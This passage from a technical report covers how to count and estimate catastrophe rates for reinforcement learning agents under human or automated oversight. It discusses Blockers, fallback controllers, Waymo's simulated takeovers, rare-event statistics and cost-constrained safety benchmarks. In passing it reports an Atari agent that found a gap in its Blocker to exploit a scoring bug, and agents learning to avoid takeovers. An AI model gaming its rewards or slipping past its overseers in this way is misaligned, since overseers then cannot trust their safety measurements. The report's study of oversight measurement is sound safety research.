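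The timing also affects what the robot learns. *GAINS* gives the robot a penalty of −1 for breaking a safety limit and −1 for the step before a human takeover, whatever the reason for the takeover. A robot trained this way learns to avoid takeovers, so its intervention rate may fall only because it has become quicker.

### What the agent would have done alone

Saunders and colleagues claim that an agent's blocked attempts show how many catastrophes it would have caused without blocking. Their Reward Shaping agent ran without blocking, so their Pong figures allow a rough check. The trained agent with blocking attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames, which would make about 160 in 16 million frames. The Reward Shaping agent caused fewer than 100 in about that many frames. These numbers agree reasonably well, given that the attempt rate is rounded.

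However, the agreement depends on keeping the penalty. The Reward Shaping agent still lost points for each catastrophe, while the agent with no oversight lost none and caused more than 10,000 catastrophes. A penalised agent's attempts are a poor guide to what would happen if there had never been any oversight.

Pong is also a favourable case, because entering the forbidden zone does nothing to the game. The paddle moves back out and play continues much as it would have after a block. In other settings, a block changes what happens next. Suppose an agent tries a fatal move five times in one episode and the Blocker stops it each time. The log contains five attempts, but without the Blocker the first would have ended the episode with one death. In Road Runner, a single dangerous frame could produce several attempts, because the Blocker made the agent choose again after each rejected move. The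 count can also be too low, as when a car that nobody stops hits one vehicle and then skids into two more.

Blocking also changes where the agent goes and what it learns. While the Space Invaders agent stayed beside the left barrier, its attempts gave no evidence about what it would have done at the other two. In Road Runner, a Blocker that stops every death also keeps the agent from collecting the Score Exploit's extra points, so the agent has no reason to keep trying to die. It would then make far fewer attempts than the number of deaths it would have caused without the Blocker.

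Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) state the difficulty formally in *SafeExplorer*. They train simulated walking robots with a fallback controller that takes over whenever the robot strays too far from an upright posture and hands back control once it has recovered. The controller is a program, not a person. During training, they can observe how often the robot leaves the safe region with the controller present, but they cannot observe β, the share of time the robot would spend outside the region if it acted alone, because training never produces that behaviour.

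They do prove a limit on how much the difference matters for reward. If r_max is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, then the long-run reward with the controller differs from the reward without it by at most

2 r_max β / (1 − γ)².

With their γ of 0.99, this limit is informative only if β is below 1%. It also applies to reward, not falls, so it cannot supply the missing count.

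In a simulator, a more direct method is to stop the learning, switch off the controller and count the agent's failures. Daneshmand and colleagues did this for Ant, a four-legged robot. The agent trained with their method fell 90 times on average in the test, while one trained by PPO without any controller fell 939 times. The test measures how often a finished agent falls in that simulator, but not how often it would have fallen without the controller while it was learning.

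Their records also allow a comparison of takeovers with falls during training. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The takeover counts come from one representative run for each robot, while the fall counts are averages over ten runs.

| Simulated robot | Takeovers in a run with the controller | Falls per run with the controller | Falls per run of PPO with no controller |
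|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 15 | 3,899 |
| Ant | 16,366 | 866 | 37,600 |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 830 | 17,458 |

On HalfCheetah there were about 20 times as many takeovers as falls by the unprotected agent, but on Ant there were fewer than half as many. One reason is that takeovers lasted about 5 steps on average on HalfCheetah and 159 on Ant, so during a single takeover on Ant, an unprotected robot might have fallen and restarted more than once. We therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert takeovers into prevented falls. Even the last column only approximates the number of prevented falls, because the unprotected agent learned from different experience.

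### Replaying driver takeovers in simulation

Nobody can safely switch off the overseer on a public road to see what happens. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, instead simulates what its cars would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), the company's own report, describes the method and its results for about 6.1 million miles of driving near Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019.

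For each takeover, the engineers gave a simulator the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed just beforehand. They let the driving software continue for a few seconds in the simulator, then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.

An overlap did not prove that a collision would have happened, because other drivers would have reacted to the car. Suppose the software was slowing for a pedestrian, and the operator saw that the pedestrian was not going to cross and resumed speed. The driver behind never brakes in the recording, so he appears to hit the simulated car as it slows. To avoid such false collisions, the engineers replaced the other driver's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve after a delay. If there was still contact, they estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact and what the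 car hit.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, including one in which a pedestrian or cyclist touched a stationary car. Simulations added 27 that the operators had prevented, for a total of 47. Schwall and colleagues report these as 18 actual and 29 simulated events, because two of the actual contacts would have been somewhat worse without the operator. Counting only actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total and misrepresented the kinds of collision involved. Of the 15 angled collisions, a type common at intersections, 14 occurred only in simulation, whereas 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions actually happened. Five of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

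The number of takeovers would have been a very poor measure of danger, because the operators made only a tiny fraction of them for safety reasons. More than 99.9% led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers for the 27 prevented contacts.

The simulated count depends on assumptions about other people. In one event, a car came the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, but the simulation still ended in a crash at 29 mph because the engineers assumed that the other driver was drunk or tired and would not swerve. If they had assumed that he would swerve, there might have been no collision. Their model also gives a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues mention a more complex alternative, which is to simulate many possible responses and give each takeover a probability of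 contact. They call the simulations informative but not definitive. Outsiders cannot repeat the count, because Waymo built the models, keeps them private and chose what to publish.

Waymo had some direct evidence from 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel, during which there was one collision. The company extended this period into September 2020 to include that collision. The combined record implies about one contact per 130,000 miles, but one collision is far too few to check that figure.

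Newer simulators that generate the future as video can introduce another error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) lists ways such a simulator may avoid a collision that should occur. The other road user may change course or fade out of view, the simulated car may leave its prescribed path, or the scene may freeze. The paper measures how often the simulator reproduces a collision in scenes that ended in accidents and how often it invents one in ordinary clips. These two rates are the simulator's equivalents of 1 − m and f, so an engineer could also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a simulated count, though it would have the same trouble when collisions are rare.

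### Steps, hours, episodes and runs

A catastrophe rate is a count divided by a measure of exposure, such as steps or hours, and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. With the fallback controller, Ant fell 866 times in 8 million steps and Go1 fell 830 times in 16 million. That is 108 falls per million steps for Ant and 52 for Go1, so Go1 looks twice as safe. But a step lasts 0.05 seconds for Ant and 0.01 seconds for Go1, so Ant trained for 111 hours of robot time and Go1 for 44. Ant therefore fell about 8 times per hour and Go1 about 19. The hourly figures are the ones to use when planning to run the robots for a working day.

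Counting catastrophes per episode raises a different problem, because an episode's length depends on how the agent behaves. If each episode ends with the first catastrophe, an agent that survives 500 steps and one that survives 5,000 both have one catastrophe per episode, although the second has a tenth as many per step. Saunders and colleagues reported the rate of attempted catastrophes in Pong as about 10⁻⁵ per frame and 10⁻² per episode. A reader comparing one of these figures with another study's rate would need to know whether each is per frame or per episode.

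Catastrophes also tend to come in bursts. In Road Runner, agents sometimes got stuck for a while in a way of playing that killed them quickly, and Saunders and colleagues warn that this makes their error bars misleading. Daneshmand and colleagues ran a rival training method ten times on Go1 and found between 523 and 6,916 falls per run, with an average of 2,132, so one run produced almost a third of all the falls. The total of about 21,000 falls does not provide that many independent pieces of evidence about the method, because a robot that has learned an unstable way of walking will fall repeatedly for the same reason.

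A statistical remedy is to treat the whole run as the unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. It calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because pairs from one paper are related. Someone studying falls could resample whole runs in the same way.

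If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the share of runs with at least one may be more useful than the average. Suppose ten runs of equal length produce 100 catastrophes. The rate per step is the same whether all 100 happen in one run or each run has ten, but nine runs meet the standard in the first case and none do in the second. Counting separate causes also helps, since in Road Runner a single gap in the Blocker brought the death rate back almost to its level without oversight.

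### Harm that happened before the count began

A count can also miss harm by starting too late. Daneshmand and colleagues report large reductions in falls compared with PPO, but they calculate these as if a fallback controller were already available. That controller also falls while it learns, and the Ant controller fell 17,723 times before the main training began. Daneshmand and colleagues include these falls in a separate calculation, which they call end-to-end accounting.

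| Simulated robot | Controller's falls in its own training | Reduction in falls, main training only | Reduction with the controller's falls included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column charges all of the controller's falls to a single run. Other runs can reuse the same controller, which spreads the cost. If P is the number of falls in its own training, F₁ the number in each later run with the controller, F₀ the number in a run without it, and n the number of runs that share it, the reduction is

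F₀ / (F₁ + P/n).

For Ant, this is 37,600 / (866 + 17,723) ≈ 2.0 for one run and about 29 for 40 runs, the number of runs in the study that used a controller.

Whether the early falls should count equally depends on where they happen. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the controllers in simulation and suggest that training on real hardware could be done in a controlled rig, where a fall does less harm. That is a fair reason to give the early falls less weight, but only if a controller trained in the rig works equally well outside it.

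Including these falls also changes the comparison with methods that need no controller. One of them, constrained policy optimization, trains a single agent to keep its cost below a limit. On Ant it fell 838 times, about the same as the 866 falls with the controller, but including the controller's training raises the latter total to 18,589. The constrained agent earned less than half as much reward, so the extra falls did come with better performance.

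A controller can make training more dangerous. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, poor controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO had without a controller. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a controller by starting it from states in which the robot is about to fall and measuring how often it recovers.

The equivalent calculation for human oversight would begin with the overseer's first day. It would include any catastrophe she failed to block while producing examples for the Blocker, and any accident people caused while collecting data, such as the falls when Rahtz and colleagues' contractors explored the 3D arena.

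## Why is the rate of a rare event so hard to estimate?

Even after an engineer has decided which events to count, the number that occur in a run depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent's true rate is two catastrophes per million steps. In a run of a million steps, it will cause none about 14% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. One run could make the agent look perfectly safe or at least twice as dangerous as it is. A longer run reduces the error only because it contains more catastrophes, so a safe agent, which causes very few, needs a very long run.

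### Tossing a biased coin

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a simple model of rare failures. They worked at NASA and were concerned with programs like those that control aircraft, which receive many inputs a second and answer each one correctly or incorrectly. The model fits a learning agent if each step is like tossing a coin that lands on "catastrophe" with probability p, where p never changes and no toss affects another. The chance of exactly k catastrophes in n steps is then

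P(k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of n.

The average count is np. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between the count and its average, is √(np(1 − p)), or almost exactly √(np) when p is tiny. The engineer estimates the rate by dividing the count by n, so her typical error, as a share of the true rate, is

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

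The typical relative error in an estimated catastrophe rate is one over the square root of the expected number of catastrophes. A typical error of 10% therefore takes about 100 catastrophes, whatever the rate, and a lower rate means a longer wait to observe them.

| Expected catastrophes | Typical error | Steps needed at 1 per 100,000 | Steps needed at 1 per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100,000 | 10 million |
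| 4 | 50% | 400,000 | 40 million |
| 25 | 20% | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| 100 | 10% | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 400 | 5% | 40 million | 4 billion |

About a third of estimates miss by more than the typical error. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock ask for an estimate within 20% of the true rate 95% of the time. This takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of cases. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an equally safe fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover that distance.

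If an agent becomes a hundred times safer, measuring its catastrophe rate to the same relative precision takes a hundred times as long. The trained Pong agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames, so observing 100 attempts would take about 10 million frames. And nobody would allow 100 real catastrophes just to get a good estimate of their rate.

### When the count is zero

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm. An engineer who removes an overseer and then sees no catastrophes is in a similar position. The observed rate is zero, but if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no events in 100 trials.

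To find out how high the true rate could plausibly be, she can look for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so she solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and it means the hospital can't rule out a risk of 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular complication.

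The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n, at least one event would occur in n trials about 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. The bound rises to 4.6/n at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7/n at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock note car makers sometimes use for components. At 95%, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

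The HIRL agent reportedly had zero catastrophes in Pong. If its run lasted about 16 million frames, like that of the agent trained with penalties alone, the rule gives an upper limit of about one catastrophe per 5.3 million frames, or about 19 per 100 million.

The table of attempted catastrophes in Pong contains an even more misleading zero. Saunders and colleagues report a rate of "0 (0)" for the agent when it always took its top-rated action and had stopped learning, where the second zero is the standard error. A standard error measures how much the results vary, so it is zero whenever every result is zero, even if a longer test would have found attempts.

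The other rows suggest that there may have been little evidence. Under the coin-toss model, the number of events is roughly the square of the rate divided by its standard error. That gives about 9 attempts for the rate of 0.012 per episode, 22 for 0.079 and 9 for 0.003. These counts are rough because Saunders and colleagues rounded the rates, and the true counts would be higher if attempts came in bursts. The first row implies about 750 episodes. A count of zero in that many episodes would have an upper limit of 0.004 per episode, which is higher than the 0.003 measured when the agent chose at random without learning, so the true rates might be the same. The evidence that learning caused the attempts is much stronger, because a fall from 0.079 to zero is far too large to be chance.

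### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The usual shortcut is x ± 1.96√x, where x is the count. Kalra and Paddock use it when they expect more than 30 events, and mention an exact interval as the alternative for fewer. With two events, the shortcut gives −0.8 to 4.8, although a count can't be negative. With no events, it gives 0 to 0, the same false certainty as in the Pong table.

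The exact method, the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, uses the coin-toss formula directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. When events are rare, the limits depend almost entirely on x.

| Catastrophes counted | Shortcut | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
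| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 to 10.8 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

Dividing the limits by the exposure gives the interval for the rate. Two catastrophes in a million steps are compatible with any rate from 0.24 to 7.2 per million, a thirtyfold range. For a count of zero, the upper limit is 3.7 rather than the 3 given by the rule of three, because the interval allows 2.5% for error at each end and the rule of three puts all 5% at the top. Waymo's single collision in 65,000 driverless miles is compatible with any rate from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million. This range is only approximate, because the company extended the period to include the collision.

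Engineers often want to know how probable each rate is, given what they have seen. Bayesian statistics answers this question, but it requires a *prior*, a statement of how probable each rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a prior with two settings, a and b, which works roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. After x failures in t hours of testing, the expected rate is

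(a + x) / (b + t).

An observer who starts with no knowledge can be represented by a prior equivalent to a = 1 and b = 0. If this observer sees no failures in t hours, the chance of no failures in the next s hours is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

A Bayesian estimate of the rate depends on the prior, especially when no events have occurred. With Littlewood and Strigini's prior for ignorance, the upper 95% limit after n trials without an event is 3/n, the same as the rule of three. Another common prior for ignorance uses a = ½, which gives a limit of 1.9/n and halves the expected rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn about such conflicts and recommend a prior that includes everything the observer knows.

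The same paper warns that relying on cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one agent has no catastrophes in 100 episodes and another has 200 in 10,000. The upper limits on their catastrophe rates are 3% and about 2.2%, so an engineer who compares limits would choose the second agent. But with Littlewood and Strigini's prior representing ignorance, the expected rates are 1% and 2%, so the first agent is the better choice if she must choose now. If she can test further, she also has much more to gain from testing the first agent.

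A strong prior can easily overwhelm the evidence. Suppose a = 1 and the engineer wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only 1,000. Under the formula, b + 1,000 must equal 1,000,000, so b must be 999,000. Before the test, she would already have had to believe that the system had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure, and she would need good evidence for that belief.

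### Two catastrophes against six

When catastrophes are rare, even a threefold difference between two counts can be due to chance. Suppose an agent causes six catastrophes with an old Blocker and two with a new one, over the same number of steps. If the two Blockers were equally good, each of the eight catastrophes would be equally likely to happen under either, like tosses of a fair coin. The chance that two or fewer would happen under the new Blocker is (1 + 8 + 28) / 256, or about 14%. Including results equally lopsided in the other direction doubles this to about 29%.

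This *two-sided p-value* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the Blockers were equally good. A value of 0.29 is weak evidence of a difference, but not evidence that they are equally good. The exact interval for the ratio of their rates runs from about 1/30 to 1.9, so the new Blocker's rate might be anywhere from a thirtieth of the other's to nearly twice as high.

With counts this small, even zero catastrophes under one Blocker may be weak evidence of a difference. Zero against five gives a p-value of 0.06, and zero against six gives 0.03. If the original comparison ran five times longer and the counts were 10 and 30, the ratio would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.002. When one Blocker runs for more steps than the other, the same test uses a biased coin. If the new Blocker ran for three times as many steps and the two catastrophe rates were equal, each catastrophe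 would have a ¾ chance of happening under the new Blocker.

An engineer can work out the exposure she needs before she starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates λ₁ and λ₂ at the usual 5% level, each agent needs about

7.85 (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

steps. If the new rate is half the old one, this gives about 47 catastrophes under the old Blocker and 24 under the new. Small improvements take much longer to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion. They assume that the human rate is already known exactly, which makes the test easier than comparing two agents whose rates are both uncertain.

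### Why training breaks the coin-toss model

The coin example assumes a fixed probability, but an agent in training keeps changing. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability varies, a tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a fault in a program may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. Programmers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failure.

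Each update to a learning agent creates a new version, whose catastrophe rate may differ from the last. The software that trained the Pong agent updated the agent's network every 20 steps, so no version lasted long enough for a useful test. The agent's probability of a catastrophic action also continued to vary widely after it had mastered the game. An engineer can stop the learning and test the frozen agent for as long as she likes, but the result applies only to that version.

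Averages over training can also hide such swings. Suppose that in every 1,000 episodes an agent has one bad stretch of 50, in which the risk of a catastrophe is 20% per episode, and is otherwise safe, so its average rate is 1%. If the risk were a constant 1% per episode, a test of 300 consecutive episodes would contain no catastrophes only 5% of the time. With the bad stretch, this happens about two-thirds of the time, because the test usually falls entirely within the safe period. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1% on the risk per episode, even though that risk will soon rise to 20%.

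The typical error is also larger when catastrophes come in bursts. If 100 catastrophes come in five bursts of 20, the error is closer to 1/√5, or 45%, than to the 10% expected if they were independent. When Daneshmand and colleagues trained the walking robot Go1 with a rival method, the robot averaged 2,132 falls per run. If every step had the same independent chance of a fall, the count would typically vary by about 46 from run to run, but the actual counts differed by thousands.

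Runs differ partly because each starts from a different *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting values and the agent's random choices. If the engineer wants to know what will happen the next time she trains an agent, each run is a single trial, however many million steps it lasts. Ten runs without a catastrophe are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so up to about 26% of future runs could still contain a catastrophe. With three such runs, the limit is 63%.

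A late change can make early results irrelevant. In Road Runner, the death rate rose after 16 million frames, and no amount of earlier data could have revealed the later rate because the agent had not yet found the gap in the Blocker. Littlewood and Strigini stress that all such predictions are extrapolations, which work only if future failures arise in the same way as past ones. They add that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, so a low rate in one setting may not carry over to another.

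### What to report instead of a single rate

These problems are much easier to spot when researchers publish the counts behind a rate. Suppose four runs, each 20 million steps long, produce the following numbers of catastrophes.

| Run | First 10 million steps | Last 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 9 |

There were 12 catastrophes in 80 million steps, or 0.15 per million, and the coin-toss model gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.26 per million. But Run D had nine catastrophes in its second half, a rate of 0.9 per million. If the rate had been constant, that many would almost never occur in any of these eight periods, so something probably changed in that run, and it needs investigating.

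A useful report gives the number of catastrophes and the exposure, broken down by run and by training period. It also gives the number of runs with at least one catastrophe, which here is all four. Readers can then calculate whatever interval they need and combine the results with those of other experiments. Results from a frozen agent belong in a separate table from results during training, because they describe different things. An entry of "0 (0)" should become something like "0 in 750 episodes, upper limit 0.4%".

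### Testing the overseer

The overseer's miss rate is also estimated from a small count. An engineer can test whether a Blocker misses fewer than 1% of attempted catastrophes by showing it attempts that people have already labelled. By the rule of three, the Blocker has to stop about 300 attempts without a miss to support that claim with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the engineer needs 473 attempts in total, and if it misses two, 628.

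Good Blockers often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would stop all 300 only 22% of the time. Even one with a miss rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The engineer should therefore plan for more examples and decide how many before she sees the results. If she kept adding examples until the results looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

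Pong had far fewer examples. The human overseer stopped about 120 attempts without missing any, which gives an upper limit of 2.5% on her miss rate. All 120 were then used to train the Blocker, so they could not also be used to test it. After the Blocker took over, a run of 16 million frames would have contained about 160 attempts. The Blocker stopped them all, which puts its miss rate below about 2%.

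At the speed of the Pong overseers, collecting 300 attempts for a test would take about 11 hours with a new agent and about nine months with one that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

The engineer can also estimate the catastrophe rate by multiplying the rate of attempts by the miss rate. If an agent attempts one catastrophe per 100,000 frames and the Blocker misses fewer than 1%, there is less than one catastrophe per 10 million frames. Showing this directly would take 30 million frames without a catastrophe. Collecting 300 attempts from the same agent takes just as many, so she saves no frames unless she can get attempts more quickly from another source, such as a clumsy new agent. But the miss rate might then be wrong for the careful agent, whose rare attempts may be harder to recognise. Reweighting the results, as in importance sampling, can correct for some of these differences.

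### The limits of testing

Some safety requirements are far too strict to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

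Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the level that a flight computer would need and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini found similarly diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and each matters less. The repaired Road Runner Blocker may fit this pattern, since the agent probably reaches any remaining gaps less often.

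Another way to get a very low failure rate is to combine safeguards. If a human and a Blocker each miss 1% of catastrophes, they will both miss 0.01% only if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli discuss the same assumption for programs that several teams write separately so that correct programs can outvote a faulty one. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A Blocker trained on a person's decisions may also learn to repeat her mistakes.

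Testing whether two safeguards fail independently can take as long as testing the whole system. Suppose two programs each fail once per 100,000 hours and fail together once per 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. A tester who concluded from this that the failures were independent would think the pair about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

A good record with similar systems helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, well below the confidence that a critical system needs.

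### Replies to the pessimists

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock's study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are much more common and seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. By his reading of their graph, a million miles without a crash would be enough, and 100 cars could drive that total in a year.

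This approach assumes that driverless crashes are no more likely to be fatal than ordinary ones. It also requires a record with no crashes, and Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor to require a report. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% improvement on the human rate of reported crashes would take 65 million miles. They agree that driving may be enough to measure crash rates, but expect it to take years.

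Tests can also be run faster. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper, faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment, including the *oracle*, the part that decides whether each result was correct. An agent in a simulator can easily take 3 billion steps, enough to show a rate below one per billion if none is catastrophic. A person who spent 0.8 seconds judging each step would need about 76 years. If a program does the judging, the share of catastrophes it misses limits what the test can show.

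Littlewood and Strigini never proposed fixed limits, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, and they also object to the common reading that they did. What a test can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much the testers can afford. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

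People disagree about what to do when the required rate is impossible to demonstrate. Some practitioners think that calculating such numbers wastes effort and tempts people to fool themselves. Others conclude that regulators are right to approve systems on the basis of good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views. They argue that choosing between development practices means asking which makes accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability. If the calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence, people need to know that before they deploy the system.

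Another option is to design the whole system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safeguards. Similarly, an engineer whose tests support a 1% miss rate for a Blocker could plan for one attempt in 100 to get through, and limit the harm with measures such as lower speeds or physical barriers.

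## What do threshold-based measures of safety show?

To count catastrophes, an overseer has to decide whether each event was one. Many researchers avoid this step by giving every unsafe moment a small cost, adding up the costs, and checking whether the total exceeds a limit set in advance. They define such measures individually and have no common name for them, so this report uses "threshold-based" for any measure of whether, how often or by how much a quantity crosses a fixed threshold, and "deviation-based" for measures of distance from a reference, such as a trusted policy. The threshold in these measures applies to an agent's record over time, whereas the Blocker's threshold applies to its score for a single action.

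### A cost and a limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, the first standard set of tasks for research on safe exploration. A simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box across a floor. It is supposed to avoid things such as marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. After each step, the environment returns a reward for progress and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot did anything unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise, so touching a vase and a gremlin at once still gives a cost of 1.

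The mathematical framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with added costs and a limit on them. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where c_t is the cost at step t, T is the number of steps in an episode and d is the limit. In words, an average episode may cost at most d. Safety Gym's experiments used a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot could spend 2.5% of its time on average doing something unsafe.

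The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Reward Shaping agent. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the engineer sets the desired level of safety and the algorithm adjusts the penalty. The usual algorithm, a *Lagrangian method*, trains the agent on its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit d. It raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the average cost is below.

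An engineer can also set several limits at once. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, defines the problem with a list of costs, each with its own limit. An engineer could then set a much lower limit for hitting a person than for entering a marked zone. Ray and colleagues instead merged all their costs into one.

### Other limits on the same cost

Let C be the total cost of one episode. A *chance constraint* is

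P(C > d) ≤ δ,

so at most a share δ of episodes may go over the limit. A *per-state constraint* is

E[c(s, a)] ≤ ε for every state s,

so whatever situation the agent is in, its next action must have an expected cost of at most ε. With costs of 0 and 1, ε is the highest allowed chance of an unsafe step. If ε is 0.025, an episode of 1,000 steps can't cost more than 25 on average. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can meet the limit of 25 and still be very dangerous in a few states.

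*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = 1 − α to q = 1,

where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the episodes do not exceed. This is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, and an engineer can put a limit on it in place of the overall average. Papers use the symbol α in opposite ways. For the worst 10% of cases, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, write α = 0.1, while Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write α = 0.9.

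Finally, the *excess* over a number of episodes is

max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + …,

where C₁ is the cost of the first episode, and so on. Only the cost beyond the limit counts.

### Three runs of a thousand episodes

Suppose three training runs each have 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode. In Run A, every episode has 25 unsafe steps. In Run B, 900 episodes have none and 100 have 250. In Run C, 995 episodes have 5, and in the other five episodes all 1,000 steps are unsafe.

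| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 | 9.975 |
| Cost rate (cost per step) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Excess | 0 | 22,500 | 4,875 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 25 | 250 | 54.75 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 25 | 250 | 502.5 |

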